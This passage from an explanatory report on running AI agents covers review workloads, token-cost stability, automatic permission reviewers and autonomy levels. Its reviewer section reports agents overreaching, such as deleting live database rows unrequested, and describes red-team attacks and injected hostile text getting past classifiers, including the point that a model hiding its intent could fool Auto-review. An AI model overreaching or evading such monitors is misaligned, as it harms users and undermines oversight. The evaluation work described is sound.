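- **Risk scores and outcomes for all proposals.** This includes a random sample of those that the guard allowed, checked afterwards by an auditor. Otherwise nobody knows how many bad actions the guard lets through at each cut-off.
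- **Catch rates and false rejection rates at different workloads.** Seeded errors should appear at random points in a shift, in busy and quiet periods, with a record of how many cases the reviewer has already handled and when the last break was.
- **The times at which each case arrives, starts review and finishes.** These give the average wait and its variation. The organisation also needs to know how long each kind of action can safely wait.
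- **The full cost of mistakes.** Bartolucci and Vivo recommend following each task after it leaves the reviewer, to see whether it comes back as a complaint or a repair. The rare, very long cases are the hardest to measure, and they have a large effect on the queue.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking much of this routinely and setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the load goes over that limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

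With these data, an organisation can compare possible cut-offs by their total cost. It can also set a standard first and look for the cheapest way to meet it. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for testing AI systems together with their human reviewers, takes this second approach and checks the chosen rule on cases that weren't used to choose it. Systems with similar accuracy can have very different review costs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that two systems tested this way differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

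Measuring fatigue is the hardest part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% early in a shift to 60% late in it, the refund shop would need about 350 seeded errors at each time. At five a week, collecting all 700 would take 140 weeks. A large company with hundreds of reviewers could do it in a few weeks, but smaller ones would have to pool their results. The shop can test its escalation rate more directly by randomly assigning each week a higher or lower rate and comparing total losses. With only about 20 bad refunds a week, it would still need many months to detect any but a large difference.

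## How can one tell whether an agent's running costs are stable?

The refund shop spends $1,892 a week on review and rework. If model usage adds $400, the running cost is $2,292 for 1,000 proposals, or about $2.29 each. One week's figure isn't enough to tell whether next week's will be similar, because agents often take a different route each time they do the same job. In tests on coding tasks, some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task.

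### Why the bill grows as an agent works

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes. Each time an agent calls its model, the software usually resends the whole history, including the instructions, earlier steps and tool results.

Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and every call adds 2,000 more. A run of 20 calls processes 580,000 input tokens. A run of 40 calls processes 1.96 million, more than three times as many. A long tool result is especially expensive early in a run, because every later call includes it again.

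Vendors cache text the model has read recently and charge less when an agent sends it again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 at the time of its tests. A million tokens cost $1.25 for ordinary input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. At those prices, the input for the 20-call run costs about 13 cents if caching works on every call and 73 cents if it never does. Caches expire, some after five minutes, so if a review takes longer than that, the vendor may charge full price for the agent's history when the agent resumes.

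### The same task at different prices

Bai and colleagues ran eight models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 500 real software problems, four times each. Newer models have since overtaken these. Runs of the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, but the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

When each task's four runs were ranked by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files, which suggests that some were repeating work without making progress. A company can also pay more for failed runs than for successful ones, because models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million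 tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

Experts' estimates of a task's difficulty predicted its cost only weakly. Of the tasks they expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average for tasks they expected to take over an hour.

The agents' own estimates were not much better, even though each agent could inspect the code before predicting how many tokens it would need. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the predictions accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to guess too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself.

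Newer models still have this problem. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected 11,712 runs from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked agents for ranges that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time. The ranges given before a run started contained it only 52.7% of the time. A forecasting program trained on earlier runs reached 82.0% before the start and 91.2% when it updated its forecast after each call. Its advantage came mostly from these updates; before the start, its average error was slightly larger than the best rival method's.

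### What one trial run can reveal

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), a follow-up from August, tested whether clearer instructions make costs more predictable, using one model, Kimi K3, and five coding tasks. Each task had 12 descriptions. One gave the solution, and the others ranged from the raw output of a failed test to a full specification. The model attempted every description 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

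Cutting the description from a full specification to a short account of what the user needed did raise the cost, by 29.7% on average and by 13% to 115% on individual tasks. Because there were so few tasks, the average is uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 5% to 59%.

But no description made the costs of repeated runs more alike. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34, so about two-thirds of the runs of a $1 task would cost between $0.75 and $1.34. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues found. A thirtyfold gap would be practically impossible if every run followed this pattern, so the extreme runs probably have a different cause, such as an agent getting stuck.

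Smékal concludes that the only way to make spending more predictable is to make it smaller, because the spread in dollars rose almost in proportion to the average cost. That is reasonable for a single run, but a company with many tasks can also predict its average cost better by spreading it over many runs. If the refund agent's runs varied by a factor of 1.34, or roughly 30%, chance would change the average cost of 1,000 runs by only about 1% from week to week.

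A single trial run made the cost of an unfamiliar task much easier to predict. Smékal's method estimates from four tasks how cost depends on the description and the thinking effort, then uses one run of a fifth task to set that task's overall cost level. Without that run, the prediction for a given description and effort was typically off by 161%. One 11-cent run reduced the error to 36%, and ten runs reduced it to 25%.

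These errors are in predictions of each setting's average cost, so the next run could still cost much more or less. A trial run that succeeds has already done the job, so the method is most useful for work that a company repeats. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, and predictions may be worse for tasks that agents often fail.

### Measures of cost stability

Cost stability is how little the running cost per task varies across repeated runs, kinds of task and weeks. Five measures cover most of what a company needs:

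- **Cost per correctly completed task** is the total running cost divided by the number of tasks that ended correctly. After rework, 994 of the refund shop's 1,000 cases end correctly, because only the six missed refunds are wrong. The cost is $2,292 ÷ 994, or about $2.31. The difference is larger for agents that often fail. One that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per correct task.
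- **The median** is the cost of the middle task when the company sorts them by cost.
- **The 95th percentile** is the cost that only the most expensive 5% of tasks exceed.
- **The coefficient of variation** is the standard deviation divided by the average. It allows a fair comparison between a 40-cent task and a $40 one.
- **Drift** is a lasting change in the weekly average, as a percentage of the average in an earlier baseline period.

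Two agents can have the same average cost per complaint even though one's costs vary much more. Suppose the shop tries two agents on 1,000 complaints each and records what they spend on model use. The steady agent spends $0.30 on 250 complaints, $0.40 on 500 and $0.50 on 250. The uneven agent spends $0.20 on 900 complaints and $2.20 on the other 100.

| Model cost per complaint | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
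|---|---|---|
| Average | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Median | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| 95th percentile | $0.50 | $2.20 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.18 | 1.50 |

Both agents cost $400. But if the number of difficult complaints doubled from 100 to 200, the uneven agent's average would rise by half, to $0.60. A manager who had planned from the median would have expected the original 1,000 complaints to cost only $200. The 95th percentile can also miss expensive runs. If only 40 of the 1,000 complaints were expensive, it would stay at $0.20 however much those 40 cost, so the shop should look at its most expensive runs individually.

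There appears to be no accepted standard for cost stability. The available definitions come from research papers, and the most developed is the "resource consistency" score that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose:

resource consistency = e^(−average coefficient of variation)

The average covers resources such as money, time and the number of calls, measured over repeated runs of the same task. A score of 1 means that every run used the same amount, and a coefficient of 0.30 gives a score of 0.74. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests. Resource use varied more in open-ended research tasks than in simulated customer service, which included refunds, so a refund agent may have steadier costs than a research agent. For most models, resource use also varied more on harder tasks.

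The score includes only successful runs, to keep variation in cost separate from failure. That makes sense for comparing models, but a company also pays for failed runs, which can be the most expensive. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent measures, repeats the score's definition. Rabanser and colleagues call for standard benchmarks and reporting norms but set no pass mark for cost. Until such norms exist, a company has to choose its own limits, preferably before it sees the results.

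### A control chart for the refund agent

A control chart helps separate ordinary variation from a real change. Walter Shewhart developed the method for manufacturing at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. The chart has a centre line at the average and a limit three standard deviations away on each side.

Suppose the refund shop records its running cost for 20 ordinary weeks. The average is $2.29 per proposal, and the weekly figures have a standard deviation of $0.10:

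upper limit = $2.29 + 3 × $0.10 = $2.59

lower limit = $2.29 − 3 × $0.10 = $1.99

The shop then plots one point a week and investigates any point outside the limits. If weekly costs follow a bell curve, about 27 in 10,000 points will be false alarms, according to teaching notes from Auburn University, or about one every seven years for the shop. The limits are approximate because, with only 20 weeks of data, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 8 to 15 cents.

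The chart is slow to reveal small changes. These are the average waits before a point crosses the upper limit:

| Lasting rise in cost per proposal | Average wait |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 44 weeks |
| $0.20 | 6 weeks |
| $0.30 | 2 weeks |

Patterns inside the limits can give an earlier warning. The US standards agency NIST gives the example of 30 points, with the first 25 above the centre line and the last 5 below it. All 30 could be within the limits, but the change still needs an explanation. The shop could also investigate whenever eight weeks in a row are above the centre line. If nothing has changed, the chance of this happening in any given eight weeks is 1 in 256. On average, this rule alone would detect a 10-cent rise after about 19 weeks.

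A chart of the total can hide changes in its parts. If the agent's model bill rose by half, from $0.40 to $0.60 per proposal, the total would be $2.49, which is still within the limits. The rise would be obvious on a separate chart of model costs, because chance would change the weekly average by less than two cents even for the uneven agent. The cost of wrong rejections varies much more. With about 49 wrong rejections a week at $8 each, chance changes the total by about 5 cents per proposal in a typical week.

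The shop should also investigate unusually low costs. If the reviewer started approving every proposal after ten seconds, review would cost about $0.13 per proposal and there would be no wrong rejections to rework. The running cost would fall to about $0.53, far below the lower limit, and the shop would pay all 20 bad refunds.

### Why losses need separate tracking

Running cost leaves out the losses from bad actions, and a company should track these separately. The refund shop expects to miss six bad refunds a week. Counts of rare, independent events usually follow a Poisson distribution. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) explains that the variance of this distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is √6, or about 2.4. Even if neither the agent nor the reviewer had changed, the count would be between 2 and 11 in about 96% of weeks.

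The financial losses vary even more. Suppose again that 4 of the 20 bad refunds each week go to fraudsters and eventually cost $1,000 each, while the rest cost $84. With a 70% catch rate for both kinds, the shop misses 1.2 frauds a week on average. The weekly loss has a standard deviation of about $1,100, or $1.10 per proposal, 11 times the 10-cent variation in running cost. If the shop put both on one chart, it would not be able to see even a doubling of the model bill.

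An agent can also go a long time without a rare, severe loss. If it causes a $50,000 loss once every two years on average, any given year has a 61% chance of having none, so a year without one is weak evidence that the risk has gone. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an average can hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves safely the other 99%.

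The shop should therefore keep a separate chart of the missed bad refunds that its audits find.

### What breaks stability

Bai and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, and Smékal all changed parts of an agent's setup or its work. Some of the effects were much larger than the usual variation between runs.

| Change | Effect on tokens or cost |
|---|---|
| Model | Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 |
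| Software that runs the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 used a median of 258,000 tokens with one program and 471,000 with another |
| Thinking effort | The highest setting cost 3.6 to 6.5 times as much as the lowest |
| Kind of task | GPT-5.4 used a median of about 22,000 tokens on exam-style questions and 763,000 on questions about long documents |

Higher running costs can be worthwhile. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 54% of coding tasks with the more expensive program and 42% with the cheaper one. In Herbold's simulations of software teams, an agent's capability mattered more than the price of its tokens, because better work needed less checking.

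Price changes affect some agents' costs more than others'. In Smékal's experiment, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, so a 50% rise in the output price would have raised the bill by about a quarter. When Bai and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost. A company needs to know its own mix of tokens to predict how new prices will affect its bill.

Forecasts based on earlier tasks are also unreliable for new kinds of task. When Ouyang and colleagues applied their program to a kind of task it had not learned from, its errors were 31% to 47% larger than those of the agents' own estimates. After it had learned from 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 15% to 18% smaller than those of the agents' estimates.

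More escalations can raise running costs as much as a change of model. Suppose the shop let software decide most refunds and sent 20% to a person. At $1.50 per review, human review would cost an average of $0.30 per proposal. If a faulty batch of kettles pushed the share to 40%, that average would rise to $0.60, even if the agent worked as before.

To find the cause of a rise in costs, the shop could rerun the same 50 old complaints every week, with payments switched off. If the cost of this fixed set rises, the model, its settings or its price has probably changed. If only the cost of live complaints rises, the complaints themselves have probably become harder. If the cost of handling each complaint varies by 30% between runs, a comparison of two weeks would have a standard error of about 6%, so a 20% rise would be noticeable. The test would cost about $20 a week. Where a vendor offers dated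 versions of a model, the shop can also keep the old version until it has tested the new one on the same set.

### What spending caps can fix

A cap stops a run when it reaches a set number of tokens, calls or dollars. It prevents a single stuck agent from running up a huge bill, and the evidence that accuracy levels off at higher costs is a good reason to have one. But a cap stops a run at the limit whether the agent is stuck or nearly finished.

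Smékal first capped runs at 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. With a cap of 120 turns, 108 of those runs finished. Most of the runs cut off at 60 turns had brief task descriptions and needed more turns. In a company, such a cap would penalise people who write short instructions, and the company would still pay for the unfinished work.

A cap can also make costs look better than they are. If the shop stops the uneven agent whenever a complaint reaches $1, the 100 difficult complaints cost $1 each instead of $2.20. This saves $120 and lowers the coefficient of variation from 1.50 to 0.86. But if a person then has to handle those complaints at $8 each, the shop spends an extra $800. The cap would be worthwhile only if the agent would have failed most of them anyway. The cost per correctly completed task must include the cost of handling the tasks that a cap cuts off.

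A completion curve, like those in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), shows how many tasks an agent finishes within each budget. The shop could draw a separate curve for each kind of complaint and set the cap where extra spending adds few finished tasks.

Token limits can also change during a run. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs with limits based on their updated forecasts. The runs used 21.3% fewer tokens under these limits than under fixed ones, and the same share reached their recorded end. The replay did not measure whether those runs had solved their tasks. In a related test, *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents partway through a task whether they can finish within a token limit.

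A cap on model use would control only $0.40 of the refund shop's $2.29 running cost. It would not limit the reviewer's time or the rework after wrong rejections. It also would not stop the duplicate kettle refund, which the agent could propose in a short, cheap run.

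## How well do automatic reviewers do the same job?

In the companies' own tests, Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught 83% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and OpenAI's caught 90%. Both blocked fewer than 1% of ordinary actions. Independent researchers then tested such reviewers on jobs whose limits the user hadn't spelled out. The reviewers approved most of the bad actions and were about as likely to block a good action as a bad one.

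### What the second model sees and decides

OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed rules to decide the easy cases. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit chosen folders and run commands but can't reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second model reviews an action only when the agent asks to do something the sandbox doesn't allow. Anthropic's Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A second model, called a classifier, judges most other actions, including commands and web requests.

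| | OpenAI's Auto-review | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its tool calls and their results | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls |
| How it decides | One review, occasionally with extra read-only checks | A fast filter, then slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags |
| After a rejection | The agent gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user | Much the same |
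| When repeated rejections stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

Anthropic removes the agent's own words from the classifier's input so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

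In the refund shop, a classifier of this kind would not see the order history, so the duplicate kettle refund would look normal. OpenAI's kind would see the earlier refund if the agent had opened the history. An ordinary program that searches for earlier refunds on the same order would be more reliable and much cheaper than either.

Both reviewers weigh the danger of an action against what the user asked for. OpenAI's reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Anthropic has some rules that no request can override and others that a specific request can. For example, a user can authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history by asking for exactly that, but a request to "clean up the repo" isn't specific enough. If Anthropic's classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

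Anthropic's fast first-stage filter missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions in the company's test and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second stage added, the system wrongly rejected 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of overreaching ones. The full system therefore distinguishes overreaching actions from ordinary ones better than the filter does (d' rose from about 2.9 to 3.6), but it is much more biased towards approval (the criterion moved from about −0.1 to 0.85).

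In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

### What an approval rate measures

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses Auto-review internally. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

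In a separate test on real requests to leave the sandbox, Auto-review approved 99.1% of actions that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer is convenient, but a program that approved everything would score 100%. The users' approvals are also a weak standard, because the reviewer got credit for approving any bad action that a user had let through.

The seven denials don't show how well the reviewer catches bad actions either. If all seven actions were bad and the reviewer catches 90% of bad actions, it missed about one other. But if all seven were harmless and 20 of the 713 approved actions were bad, the reviewer missed every bad action it saw. Someone would have to check a sample of the approvals to find out. Trębacz and colleagues also give an "effective approval rate" of 99.93%, which counts the 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed as approved. An agent can still do damage inside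 a sandbox, for example by deleting unsaved work in a folder it is allowed to edit.

The catch rate is a better measure of safety. OpenAI created most of its test cases artificially because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overreach cases, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of cases in which outside text had hijacked the agent, but only 90.2% once the test also covered destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They may be right, but then some of the labels were wrong and need correcting before anyone can use the score. They also give no case counts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

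### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has compared manual approval with automatic review (auto mode) in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session for harm. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

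This is useful evidence because the work was real, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was still optional, so users who chose it may have differed from the others in experience, habits or tasks. Someone working on a live database, for example, might well have kept manual approval on because the work was dangerous.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 63 manual and 72 automatic sessions would have contained serious harm, so auto mode would have the worse record. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to rule this out.

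The grading model had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for an action, which is the question that Anthropic's classifier most often gets wrong. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will count some of auto mode's misses as harm that the user requested. Anthropic could check this by having people grade a random sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

### Testing by outside companies

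Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in the classifier. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

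Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is more convincing than a company's retest on known cases because some of the attacks were hidden from Anthropic. But Anthropic didn't report whether the new version also blocked more ordinary actions, so part of the gain may come from a stricter threshold. It also warns that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

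Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile text could make agents do something harmful. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded even with the permission checks switched off, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to catch, and the result is little evidence of how well the reviewer works. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.0% with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. The sandbox and the reviewer together seem to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since that test.

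### When the user never states the limits

The least favourable results come from AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine software maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal but doesn't specify exactly what the agent may touch or how risky the work is. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on these requests and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions they judged bad (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

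besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, identifies the researchers as a team from HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich, and puts the totals at 115 misses and 27 catches. Together with the paper's other rates, these totals imply that 51 of the misses were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. It saw the other 64 and approved them.

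The classifier blocked 29.7% of the bad actions and 31.9% of the good ones among the 160 that reached it. That gives a d' of about zero, compared with 3.6 in Anthropic's own test.

Ji and colleagues put the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% down to a different workload and don't see a contradiction. There are several ways in which the two tests could differ so much:

- **Test items.** Anthropic's 52 bad actions came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later. A person had therefore noticed every one of them. Ji and colleagues chose requests that were ambiguous on purpose.
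- **Coverage.** The 81% includes the file edits. Without them, the miss rate is 70.3%.
- **Labels.** A language model supplied the labels for AmPermBench, with some human checking according to besthub.dev. An action can break the intended limits and still fit the words of the request.
- **Product version.** The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the model and the information it receives.

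In a newer study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 requests to current versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. They replaced the model's labels with a fixed answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. The reviewers still approved 13 of 24 bad actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code, so old software and unreliable labels can't explain most of the wrong approvals. Claude Code's 54% is lower than the earlier 70%, but with only 24 actions the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

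The missing limits explain much more. Of the 143 bad actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention that limit.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again.

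| | Bad actions approved: original request | Bad actions approved: limits stated | Good actions blocked: original request | Good actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers hadn't simply become stricter. Their d' rose from slightly below zero to between about 2.5 and 3.4. The rows can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent.

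Using a more capable model did not make up for a lack of stated limits. With a stronger model, Codex's reviewer missed 82 of the 84 bad actions, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model always refused to answer at the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 legitimate actions, wrong rejections rose from 23 to 134.

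Showing the reviewers tool results helped only once the limits were clear. When nine models took the same test with the original requests, the miss rate stayed at about 60% even with tool results. With the limits stated, tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The refund shop would similarly need both a written rule against paying twice and an order history that the reviewer can see.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did, and in 384 new runs none of the three proposed an action outside them. This matters more than the improvement in review, because reviewers don't need to catch bad actions that agents never propose. But Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Ordinary users would leave things out, and people in the permission study mostly put such decisions off when asked to write rules.

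Some mistakes remained even when the reviewer interpreted the limits correctly. In one round, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A company that wants firm limits has to tell the reviewer not to approve actions that breach them, even when the risk is low.

People may have an advantage on such requests, because a user usually knows whose files they meant. An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it has no access to intentions that nobody has written down. Neither AmPermBench study tested people on the same actions, so it is unclear how often users would have noticed.

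### Checking what a command does

A reviewer needs to know what an action will do before it can apply even a clear rule. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a reviewer that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records the effects and shows them to a model. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

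Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the record of effects, the same model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the record, Caper blocked it in 1.0% of the twins and 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Replacing Claude Code's own classifier with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

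The extra cost was small, at 1.9 cents per task instead of 1.7. But restoring a workspace can't bring back an email or a payment that has left it. The refund shop could still try each refund on a copy of its accounts, where a second payment for the kettle would show up.

### What the companies still leave to people

OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

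Some decisions also go to people by design. When OpenAI's Codex operates other programs on a user's computer, the user must still approve access to each app. Users can also allow a single retry of an action that Auto-review denied, although the reviewer may deny it again. Claude Code users can require an approval prompt for chosen commands, such as those that upload code. Anthropic cautions that these rules match the beginning of a command, so the same upload written differently may not trigger the prompt.

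Customers similarly keep human review for some actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every step by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages to other people without approval, and an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so they show sensible practice more than typical practice.

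Leaving the hardest cases to people works only if people look at them properly. People might pay more attention to three interruptions in 10,000 actions than to 720. But people in the permission study were no stricter when automatic screening spared them some prompts. Neither company has published a catch rate for the decisions its system hands back to users.

### Testing a person and a machine on the same items

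A fair comparison of human and automatic reviewers must give them the same proposals and information, and count both misses and false alarms. Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers reported only the misses.

The refund shop could save 100 bad refunds and a matched good version of each, with payments switched off. Two people would each judge one version of every pair, so that between them they covered all 200. The automatic reviewer keeps no memory from one decision to the next, so it could judge both versions. Everyone would get the same policy and order history. Suppose these were the results for the bad refunds:

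| | Machine rejected | Machine approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Person approved | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The machine caught 78 and the people caught 70. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired decisions, uses only the 28 refunds on which they disagreed. If both were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would happen about 18% of the time. So the shop couldn't conclude that the machine was better.

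According to the table, the shop would catch 88 of the 100 bad refunds if it stopped every refund that either the people or the machine rejected. But it would also stop any good refunds that either of them wrongly rejected. If the people wrongly rejected 5 good refunds and the machine 4, with one in common, 8 customers would have to wait.

The shop should run the automatic reviewer several times, because its answers can change. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 bad actions in Yang and colleagues' original runs, then 10 and 16 when they submitted the same actions twice more. A second round, with people and the automatic reviewer each given only the information they normally see, would show whether a weak result comes from poor judgement or missing information.

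Saved proposals can't show what an agent does after a rejection, so the shop also needs a live trial. The shop could randomly assign each new complaint to a person or the automatic reviewer, which would avoid the problem of users choosing their own mode. An auditor who doesn't know which one decided would then count the bad refunds that were eventually paid, including any the agent proposed again in another form.

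## What should be shown before an agent is given wider authority?

Suppose the refund shop wants to let its agent pay small refunds without asking anyone. Before raising the agent's authority level in this way, the shop needs a promotion gate, which is a set of conditions the agent must meet. Researchers have designed several such gates, but those who designed the two most detailed ones below haven't tested whether they promote the right agents. Many gates judge an agent by how often people correct it, which is of little use until someone has measured how many bad actions those people miss.

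### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The last column applies these levels to the refund shop.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | An employee handles the complaint and asks the agent to find the order |
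| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The employee takes the difficult complaints and the agent takes the cracked kettles |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and acts | The agent asks whether to treat a late parcel as lost |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | A reviewer approves or rejects each refund |
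| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off | The agent pays every refund by itself |

The shop is therefore already at the fourth of the five levels. The fifth is a big step further, because the person becomes an observer who can't correct the agent and has only an emergency off switch. The shop wants a level in between, where the agent would pay small refunds alone, an auditor would check some of them later, and larger refunds would still wait for approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, includes a "monitored" level of this kind, where the agent acts first and people review its work afterwards.

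### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice made by the developer, separate from its ability. They describe one agent, with the same model, tools and task, working at all five levels. A company can make a very capable agent ask before every refund, or let a weak one act alone on simple tasks.

They also suggest testing how much help an agent needs by running it alone on a set of tasks, then adding more user involvement in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. This measures ability but doesn't account for how serious the failures are. An agent that reaches a 95% target alone may still fail one task in 20, and those failures could be trivial or disastrous.

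Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe two agents that ExxonMobil deliberately holds one level below what they can do. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could run the whole repair alone, but a person approves the consequential steps because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues don't report error rates for either agent, so these cases illustrate the difference between capability and permission but don't show that ExxonMobil chose the right levels.

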